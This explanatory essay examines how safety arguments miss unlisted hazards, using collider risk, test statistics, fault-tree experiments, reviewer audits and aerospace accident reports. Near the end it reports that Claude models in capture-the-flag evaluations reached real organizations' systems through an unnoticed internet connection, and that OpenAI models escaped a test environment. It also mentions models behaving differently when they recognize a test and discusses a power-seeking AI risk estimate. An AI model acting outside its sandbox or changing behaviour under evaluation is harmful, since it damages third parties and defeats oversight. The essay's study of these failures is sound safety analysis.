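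Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the yearly chance of it producing matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the physicists calculated.

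The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been there to do the calculation. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can therefore have a true conclusion. The chance of that depends on P(X given not A), the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

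Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate estimate, but it would probably raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in ten million per year for their imaginary model. Under that limit, a safety case with one chance in a thousand of being flawed is acceptable only if the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw is at most one in 10,000, and someone would have to argue for that figure too.

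A second, independent argument greatly reduces the doubt. If two such arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and could quickly consume the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. This second argument works even if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

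### What clean tests can show

Testing a single condition does not affect the last term of the bound, but a trial of the whole system does, because it can reveal harm through any pathway, including one that nobody has thought of.

If each trial independently fails with the same probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value is called the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

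After 1,000 harmless changes by its agent, the retailer can therefore put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per change. At 50 changes a week, that bound allows almost eight outages a year. To lower the bound to 10% per year, the retailer would need about 30 years without an outage, or one year without an outage in each of 30 similar shops. A bound of one in ten million per year would take 30 million years.

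Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft-control software that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended such requirements as reasonable because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

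Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so only another long run without failures can show that it worked. The retailer would face the same problem whenever it switched to a new version of its agent.

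The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative, and they knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. If the documentation was accurate in all 1,000 of the retailer's trials, the clean record provides very little evidence of how the agent handles an outdated page. It provides similarly little evidence of how an AI model behaves in real use if the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. To rely on the trials, the retailer has to assume that they covered everything important in real use, which is a completeness premise about the tests.

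### Multiplying conditions

If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Someone could apply this arithmetic to the eight conditions that a critic listed for DeepMind's plan, but the meaning of the result would depend on the kind of condition. If each condition is necessary, the plan's chance of success is at most 43%, and any further necessary condition can only lower that limit. If the eight are jointly sufficient, the chance is at least 43%, because the plan might also succeed in some other way. If they are neither, 43% is not an upper or lower limit.

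Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks that people who multiply long chains of probabilities often get answers that are far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky also identified a likely error in the method. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him as saying that forecasters must estimate each probability on the assumption that "every prior stage went through". A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher.

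In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of this kind to estimate the chance that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the value of power | 65% |
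| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

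The product is about 5%. Carlsmith names three ways such a chain can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every added premise lowers the product. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false.

He rewrote the argument with fewer premises and also in terms of things going well, to counter the first two biases. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he made the new probabilities consistent with the old ones. He also points out that fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. He accepts the third point and calls his figure a lower bound, which he would raise by a percentage point or two to cover other routes to catastrophe. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a much larger increase than that.

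The third point matters most for safety arguments. Adding up the risks from known pathways to harm also gives only a lower bound on the total risk, because each omitted pathway can add to it.

### Correlation and alternatives

The 43% figure assumes that the conditions are independent. With eight conditions at 90% each, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Correlation matters much less when there is little doubt about each condition. For five conditions at 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%.

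Correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every condition to hold, but it hurts a plan that relies on backups. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once 0.1% of the time. If the same events defeat all three, the safeguards will all fail at once 10% of the time.

Listing alternatives can also exaggerate a risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. A critic of the retailer might imagine 20 unlisted pathways and give each a modest-sounding 1%, for a total of up to 20%. If the right figure were 0.1% each, the total would be at most 2%. Few people can reliably tell 1% from 0.1% by intuition, so a long list of imagined pathways is poor evidence for a large last term.

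### Formulas for confidence

Engineers have proposed many formulas for calculating confidence in a safety case's top claim from confidence in its parts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) choose the formula according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. The choice makes a large difference, as these four results for three subclaims with confidence 90%, 85% and 80% show.

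| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may be correlated in any way | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each is independent support for the whole claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

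Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two for general use, because in a large argument they always give very low confidence in the top claim. Multiplication is still right when each step depends on the one before. In one AI safety case, the developer had to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the case and take the system offline within a week. Confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 21.8% for the whole sequence.

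Whichever formula they use, Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim, where the completeness premise belongs. If the retailer were 99.5% confident that it had controlled the listed hazards but only 90% confident that the list was complete, its confidence in the top claim would be 89.6%. As with the bound, more work on the listed hazards could raise this to 90% at most. The method is cautious because it leaves out the chance that a system is safe even though the list is incomplete.

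Earlier formulas did not always treat completeness this way. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA report, 2016; journal article, 2017) and found counterexamples to nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

Zhao and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to assess the argument "Hazards A and B have been eliminated, so system S is safe." They were 90% confident that the two hazards were gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway produced one of their counterexamples by changing only the 85% figure.

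| Confidence that the list is complete | Resulting confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete would still be 86% confident that the system is safe. All three results fit the formula 0.9 × (1 − 0.04q), where q is the doubt about the list, so this doubt can reduce confidence by at most 4% of its value, from 90% to 86.4%. That limit comes from probabilities that Zhao and colleagues put into the network and called "very arbitrary". Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication would instead give 89.9%, 76.5% and 0.09%.

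Averaging, like several other techniques, lets strong evidence about most hazards hide a failure on one. If 19 equally weighted hazards score 99% and one scores 5%, the average is 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every claim as true, and that no reviewer would accept a claim at 5%. This is a good answer if the reviewers catch the weak claim, but then the failure is caught by their judgment, and the formula adds little.

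A method that avoids the known counterexamples may still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results with it, and whether systems that score high on confidence have fewer accidents. They found no strong evidence of either for any of the twelve techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby support their own method with derivations and worked examples, so it lacks such evidence too.

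### Whether to put a number on completeness

Words and numbers can both mislead decision-makers about risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as a reason to use numbers, because before the invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which managers relied on a low numerical estimate of risk even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a precise figure more than they should.

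Numerical confidence is especially hard to justify for completeness, because nobody can count the pathways missing from a list. A statement such as "we are 93% confident that the list is complete" looks like a measurement but is usually only an impression. Multiplying that number into a single figure for the whole system makes this harder to see.

A number is more useful as a requirement. If the retailer will accept a 2% chance of a costly outage per year, the chance of one through an unlisted pathway must be below 2%, however well the agent does in its tests. The company then needs evidence for that limit. Outage-free operation alone would take about 150 shop-years to provide it, so the company would need other reasons, such as how it compiled the list and who checked it. If those reasons are weak, it can change the system instead. For example, being able to restore any deleted data within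 minutes would protect it against many pathways nobody has listed.

When the limit for a catastrophic risk is as low as one in ten million, neither trials without failures nor expert impressions can show that the risk from whatever the list omits is that small. Developers should then report that risk separately, as a rough range with reasons or as unknown, rather than leave it out.

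## Experiments and audits on noticing what is missing

Readers of a safety argument have to allow for whatever its author left out. Psychologists have tested how well people do this with incomplete fault trees, and engineers have checked published safety cases for faulty steps.

### A car that will not start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), with specific causes under each, such as lights left on. A seventh branch, "all other problems", listed no causes. The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many came from each branch.

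Two other groups of students received the same task with three of the six branches missing. Every group read in the instructions that the branches on the page probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students who allowed properly for the missing branches would have moved the whole share of those branches to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

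| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. When those branches were missing, the share attributed to "all other problems" rose by only about 6 percentage points. The rest of that 39% went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

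The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which understates this difference a little, though with so few mechanics it could be chance. Even the mechanics, who repair these faults for a living, accounted for less than half of what was missing.

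In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. This result is more worrying for safety arguments because it suggests that a developer could make a system look safer by listing fewer hazards.

The figures in the last column come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, and nobody compared them with repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates were inconsistent, but not which were accurate. Participants also estimated only how big the gap was, not what was in it, and a mechanic asked to name a missing system might have said "ignition" at once.

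### Why people overlook the missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability.** People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A printed branch supplies examples, and a missing one doesn't.
- **Ambiguity.** People fit the missing causes under the remaining branches. A bad cable between the battery and the starter could count as a battery problem, for instance. Hirt and Castellan had proposed this explanation in 1988.
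- **Credibility.** People assume that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow had people generate causes and sort causes into categories, and varied the credibility of the experiment's cover story. They found that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity made the estimates worse when the tree's designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like.

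If ambiguity were the whole explanation, moving the missing share to the battery branch would not be a mistake, and clearer definitions would solve the problem. Clearer definitions would help even if ambiguity were only part of the explanation. For example, one hazard on the retailer's list was that the agent makes changes nobody asked for. A reader might assume that this covers deleting a table the checkout needs, since nobody asked for a broken checkout, and so not notice that the list leaves out changes someone did ask for.

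The result on credibility suggests that warning people to be suspicious would do little to correct their underestimates of "all other problems". Such a warning might help if people made these underestimates because they trusted the author. The original instructions already contained a mild warning.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers another explanation. It argues from five studies that people start by assigning an equal probability to every listed category, then adjust too little toward what they believe. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so the branches left after pruning tend to be given higher probabilities.

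This can't fully explain the car results. Someone who starts at 25% and believes that the true share is higher should end up above 25%. The full-tree answers put that share between 44% and 61%, yet all three groups with pruned trees gave "all other problems" less than 25%. Some other influence, probably availability, must have lowered their estimates. This is compatible with the 2005 paper, which claims only that the older explanations cannot fully account for its own results.

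If the paper is right, a reader's estimate depends on how the author divides up the hazards. The retailer's five hazards and an "other" category make six, so an equal share is about 17%. If the company splits the first hazard, helping someone mount an attack, into five kinds of attack, there are ten categories and an equal share is 10%. A reader who starts from that figure will tend to give a lower estimate for the unlisted hazards, although the company has learned nothing about them. People who knew more about the subject showed less bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

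### Possible remedies

One remedy is to break "all other problems" into named possibilities. Tversky and Koehler's support theory, a 1994 account of how people judge probability, predicts that this raises the total probability people assign to them. But somebody has to think of the possibilities first, and the total can then rise too far. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing a rare hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite biologists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Naming hazards uses one bias to correct another, so there is no reason to expect the final estimate to be right.

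A list of the kinds of hazard that people tend to miss might help them think of those hazards. Slovic and colleagues drew up such a list from past failures, and each of its six entries suggests a question about the retailer's agent.

| What experts have tended to overlook | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Human error in running a technology | What happens if the reviewer misreads a change? |
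| Limits of current scientific knowledge | What do the alignment tests fail to measure? |
| How a system works as a whole | Which other programs use the database? |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Does the wiki get less accurate each month? |
| How people respond to safety measures | Do reviewers take less care because the agent passed its tests? |
| One event that defeats several safeguards | What could mislead both the agent and the reviewer? |

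The last question leads almost directly to the wiki, but it was written with the help of hindsight. The list describes past mistakes, so it has the same limit as Walton's critical questions. Slovic and colleagues report no test of whether people who use the list find more of what is missing.

Asking people how sure they are is a poor substitute for such a search. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time at odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time at odds of a million to 1 or more. A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and was urged to match its odds to its accuracy. It did somewhat better, but was still right only 83% of the time at odds of 50 to 1 or more.

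Experts also did badly when they had to go beyond their data. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the 50% figure had been right for each range, and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers shared the same theories, but reviewers of a safety case usually share theories too.

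The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had the same problem. It estimated the probability of a core melt and gave error bands around its figures. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

None of these experiments asked people whether a list was complete, but they give another reason to distrust a precise figure for how complete a list is, especially when the figure comes from the people who compiled the list.

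### Two readers and three safety cases

Estimating the size of a gap is different from finding one in a long technical argument. In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, reported what happened when two of them tried the second task. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge of the industry:

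- a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe (nine pages of GSN diagrams)
- a proposal to store radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, for at least ten million years (22 pages of text)
- a preliminary study of a single safety case for all of Europe's airspace (two pages of GSN diagrams)

The two reviewers worked separately and marked every step they considered faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

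| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

(Reviewer A first marked a third fallacy in the waste case, but the two later agreed that the reasoning was sound.)

Each reviewer found about 60% of the combined total, and only 18% of the fallacies were found by both. Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers marked repeated fallacies. In the aircraft case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same bad inference repeated. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked only the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different fallacies in that case, but the agreement is no better, because the repeated inference is the only one both reviewers found.

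The results for missing material are more striking, though they rest on only five cases. The reviewers recorded these as "omission of key evidence", and only one reviewer noticed each omission. One was in the waste case, where a panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to analyze. Reviewer B saw nothing wrong, but Reviewer A thought the argument should also mention scenarios the panel had considered and rejected, and explain why. A was asking for evidence for the completeness premise.

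Both reviewers did notice two fallacies of composition. The airspace study argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, but it ignored handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. This gap may have been easier to spot because the argument mentions both the regions and the whole, so a reader only has to ask how they are connected, whereas nothing in the text prompts a reader to think of a rejected scenario.

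Greenwell and colleagues expected fallacies to be common, chose the cases for readability, and had members of their own team read them. Two of the three cases were preliminary. Their counts therefore can't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. They also judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

### A checklist of fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues next compared five general lists of fallacies, the longest with 107 entries, and reduced them to 33 that they thought likely to appear in safety arguments. They grouped these by the kind of argument they occur in, so that an engineer with no training in logic could look up the relevant ones. For example, a reviewer checking a statistical argument would turn to the mathematical fallacies, which include relying on too small a sample.

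One entry, "arguing from ignorance", fits the completeness premise exactly. Its example is an argument that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. The GSN standard later used almost the same sentence as its example of an assumption. Greenwell and colleagues accept such an argument if its author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing, much like the inference from the flight database.

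Some of their exclusions are harder to defend. They left out affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, on the grounds that purely deductive arguments can be checked mechanically. But people make these mistakes in ordinary prose, as White did when he called his list for the Walkman sufficient. A reviewer using the checklist could still object that such an argument lacks evidence, but the checklist has no entry for the mistake itself.

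The checklist also omits fallacies about refutations, because refutations seldom appeared in safety cases. Some safety cases have since adopted eliminative argumentation, which consists mainly of refuting doubts, so a current version of the checklist would need to include those fallacies.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test the checklist. Students and professional engineers would mark arguments as fallacious or sound, some with the checklist and some without it. This is a good design for measuring whether reviewers get better at recognizing the 33 fallacies. It would be less useful for measuring whether they get better at noticing a missing hazard, which takes knowledge of the system as well as of logic.

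Cost is another obstacle. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) observed in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people still reviewed safety arguments by hand, which required expensive expertise. They proposed using software to find the fallacies instead.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent reviews make it possible to estimate how many faults neither reviewer found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If A finds a faults, B finds b, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is

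N ≈ (a × b) / m

If B found m of A's a faults, B probably found about the same fraction of all the faults. Greenwell and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their figures are enough to make it. In the airspace study, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If the 8 fallacies B found are 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, which leaves about 6 that neither found.

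In the aircraft case, counting the repeated inference once, A found 12 fallacies and B found 4, with one common to both. The estimated total is 48, of which they found 15. This estimate is extremely rough because it depends on a single shared fallacy, and a second shared fallacy would have halved it to 24.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults, which makes m too large and the estimated total too low. Reviewers with the same training or source of information also miss the same things. If the retailer had hired two reviewers who both relied on the wiki, they might have found exactly the same faults, and the estimated number of remaining faults would then have been zero.

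The estimate can also be too high when reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault, because they will share few findings even if both read carefully. In the aircraft case, A and B each marked two uses of ambiguous language, and none of the four were the same. Some of this is probably a difference in taste.

So the estimate is most useful as a warning. If the findings of two competent reviewers overlap little, that is a good reason to hire a third. Close agreement is reassuring only if the reviewers had different backgrounds and sources. A developer who pays for a single review can't make the comparison.

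### Diagrams, plain text and accidents

The only one of Greenwell's three cases written entirely as text had two fallacies in 22 pages, while the two sets of GSN diagrams had 43 in 11 pages. These counts don't show that diagrams lead to worse arguments, because the cases had different subjects and authors. Both reviewers found the text case, which was about waste, the most compelling, so it may have been a better argument regardless of format. A diagram may also make a bad step easier to see, in which case a higher count is an advantage of using diagrams.

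A fair comparison would present one argument in both forms, with the same gaps planted in each, and randomly assign each reader to one form. It would show which form helps readers find gaps, but not whether using that form makes systems safer.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill took up that larger question for NASA in a 2017 report called *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. A safety case might work by making designers notice a hazard, by helping a regulator reach the right decision, or by reducing accidents, and it could do one of these without the others. Reducing accidents matters most, but it is the hardest effect to test because serious accidents are rare. A study would need many similar systems, some with safety cases and some without, and companies that write them probably differ in other ways from companies that don't.

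### Language models as reviewers

If two human readers miss different things, language models might be an inexpensive way to add readers. Two studies from 2024 tried this. Gohar and colleagues, who developed CoDefeater, prompted language models for defeaters to the safety arguments of two systems and reported that the models found known defeaters and plausible new ones. Shahandashti and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo could interpret the notation of eliminative argumentation and produce several types of defeater. Both teams presented their results as preliminary, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these studies are better evidence that the idea is workable than of how well it works now.

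The natural way to score such a model is to compare its output with a list of defeaters that experts have found. Suppose an argument has 20 real defeaters, and the experts know of 10. The model proposes 16. Eight are on the experts' list, four are real but missing from the list, and four are worthless.

| Measure | Scored against the experts' list | Scored against all real gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps the model found | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
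| False alarms among its proposals | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The list makes the model look better at finding gaps than it is, and more prone to false alarms. Experts can correct the false-alarm figure by examining the eight proposals that didn't match the list, but they can't correct the figure for gaps found, because they don't know that there are 20 gaps. A model that found all ten known gaps could still have missed all ten unknown ones.

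A model may also score high by recalling answers from its training data, which is possible if the safety case and its defeaters were public before training ended.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by removing a condition from a sound argument and asking the model what is missing, much as Fischhoff and his colleagues removed branches from the tree. The researchers then know the answer, and the model has not seen it. But somebody already knew about every condition removed this way, so a model's success at finding them is only indirect evidence that it can find conditions nobody has thought of.

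False alarms matter because people have to check them. A model could list 500 doubts about the retailer's agent. If five identify real gaps and each doubt takes ten minutes to check, an engineer spends almost 17 hours for every real gap. That would be a small expense for a nuclear power station, but a shop might not pay for it. An engineer who has just dismissed 300 doubts in a row may also dismiss the next one too quickly.

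A harder test would use safety arguments written before an unexpected failure. Researchers would give each argument to a model whose training ended before the failure, prompt it to list possible gaps, and check whether the list included what later went wrong. This would test the model on a real gap that the original experts missed. The test would leave out gaps that have not yet caused a failure, and it would need enough failures with reliable accounts of their causes.

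## Accident and incident reports in which a condition was missing

After a serious accident, investigators can usually read the safety documents approved beforehand, so their reports show what an organization relied on and what it left out. Three aerospace accidents and several AI incidents from 2026 have reports of this kind.

### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

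The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod. It was supposed to show that engineers had identified each hazard, assessed it and reduced it to a tolerable level. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was listed as H73. But BAE Systems had handed over its work with 40% of the hazards marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team then rated H73 tolerable without good evidence. The argument lacked any assurance that somebody had dealt with each listed hazard.

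Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Leveson later warned of a similar problem when she argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias.

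The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Nimrod entered service in 1969, but the RAF only began refueling it in the air in the 1980s, so the earlier years provided no evidence about leaks during in-flight refueling.

The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave singled out a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. He had proposed calling them "risk cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he wanted them to be, among other things, succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown".

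### Ariane 5 flight 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket flew for the first time on June 4, 1996, and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the two units that measured the rocket's position and motion.

The project had several reasons to trust these units. The software had worked on Ariane 4, the units had passed their own tests, and each could take over if the other failed. The programmers had also looked for calculations that might produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. They found seven, protected four, and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

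On Ariane 4, the engineers were right that the three unprotected values would stay small enough. The missing condition was that Ariane 5 would fly like Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and one of the three values became too large. Both inertial reference units ran the same software, so both shut down almost at once. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running on Ariane 4 so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown.

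The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for the guidance units, so tests of the units didn't include it. When engineers later tested the whole guidance system, they simulated the units because the real ones had already passed their own tests. Each group could reasonably think that another test covered the problem. The board found that reviewers had not fully analyzed the software's limits or realized that the tests could not expose them.

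The board recommended switching off the calculation after lift-off, testing with real equipment and realistic flight paths, and bringing outsiders into reviews. It also wanted engineers to identify every assumption in the software about the values it would receive, which amounts to writing down the missing premises. The old fault did not recur on the second flight, in October 1997, but fixing it had not revealed another problem, which made the rocket roll more than expected and leave its payload in too low an orbit.

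### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

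Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it with a procedure they already knew. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, this assumption followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated a malfunction in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". Designers may let one failed part cause a "major" malfunction, so relying on a single sensor looked acceptable.

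The missing condition was that pilots would still recognize the problem when a failed sensor also triggered other warnings. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement without the sensor failure behind it, so they had only one fault to identify. On the accident flights, the same failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, and the crews faced what appeared to be several faults at once.

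Boeing already had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds, the figure in the guidance. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA approved the design without understanding it well. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved in the work, to assess Boeing's plans independently. Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete function. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification engineers later told government auditors that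 they hadn't known about the increase.

After the first crash, the FAA still relied on the assumption about pilots. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind crews of the existing procedure, and in December it estimated that an unrepaired fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The crew of the second plane to crash began the procedure but could not regain control.

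Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated commands as its second. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. Pilots also have to train in a simulator for a malfunction.

### Claude models that were supposed to be offline

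AI developers measure hacking skill with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. They often switch off the safeguards that protect the public, to see what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model is isolated from real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which one condition, that the model had no internet access, was false. Anthropic had written in its instructions that the condition held, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner that built the test environments, knew this. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

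Anthropic discovered the three incidents because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic started checking its records two days later, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking every possible internet connection before the tests and monitoring the runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

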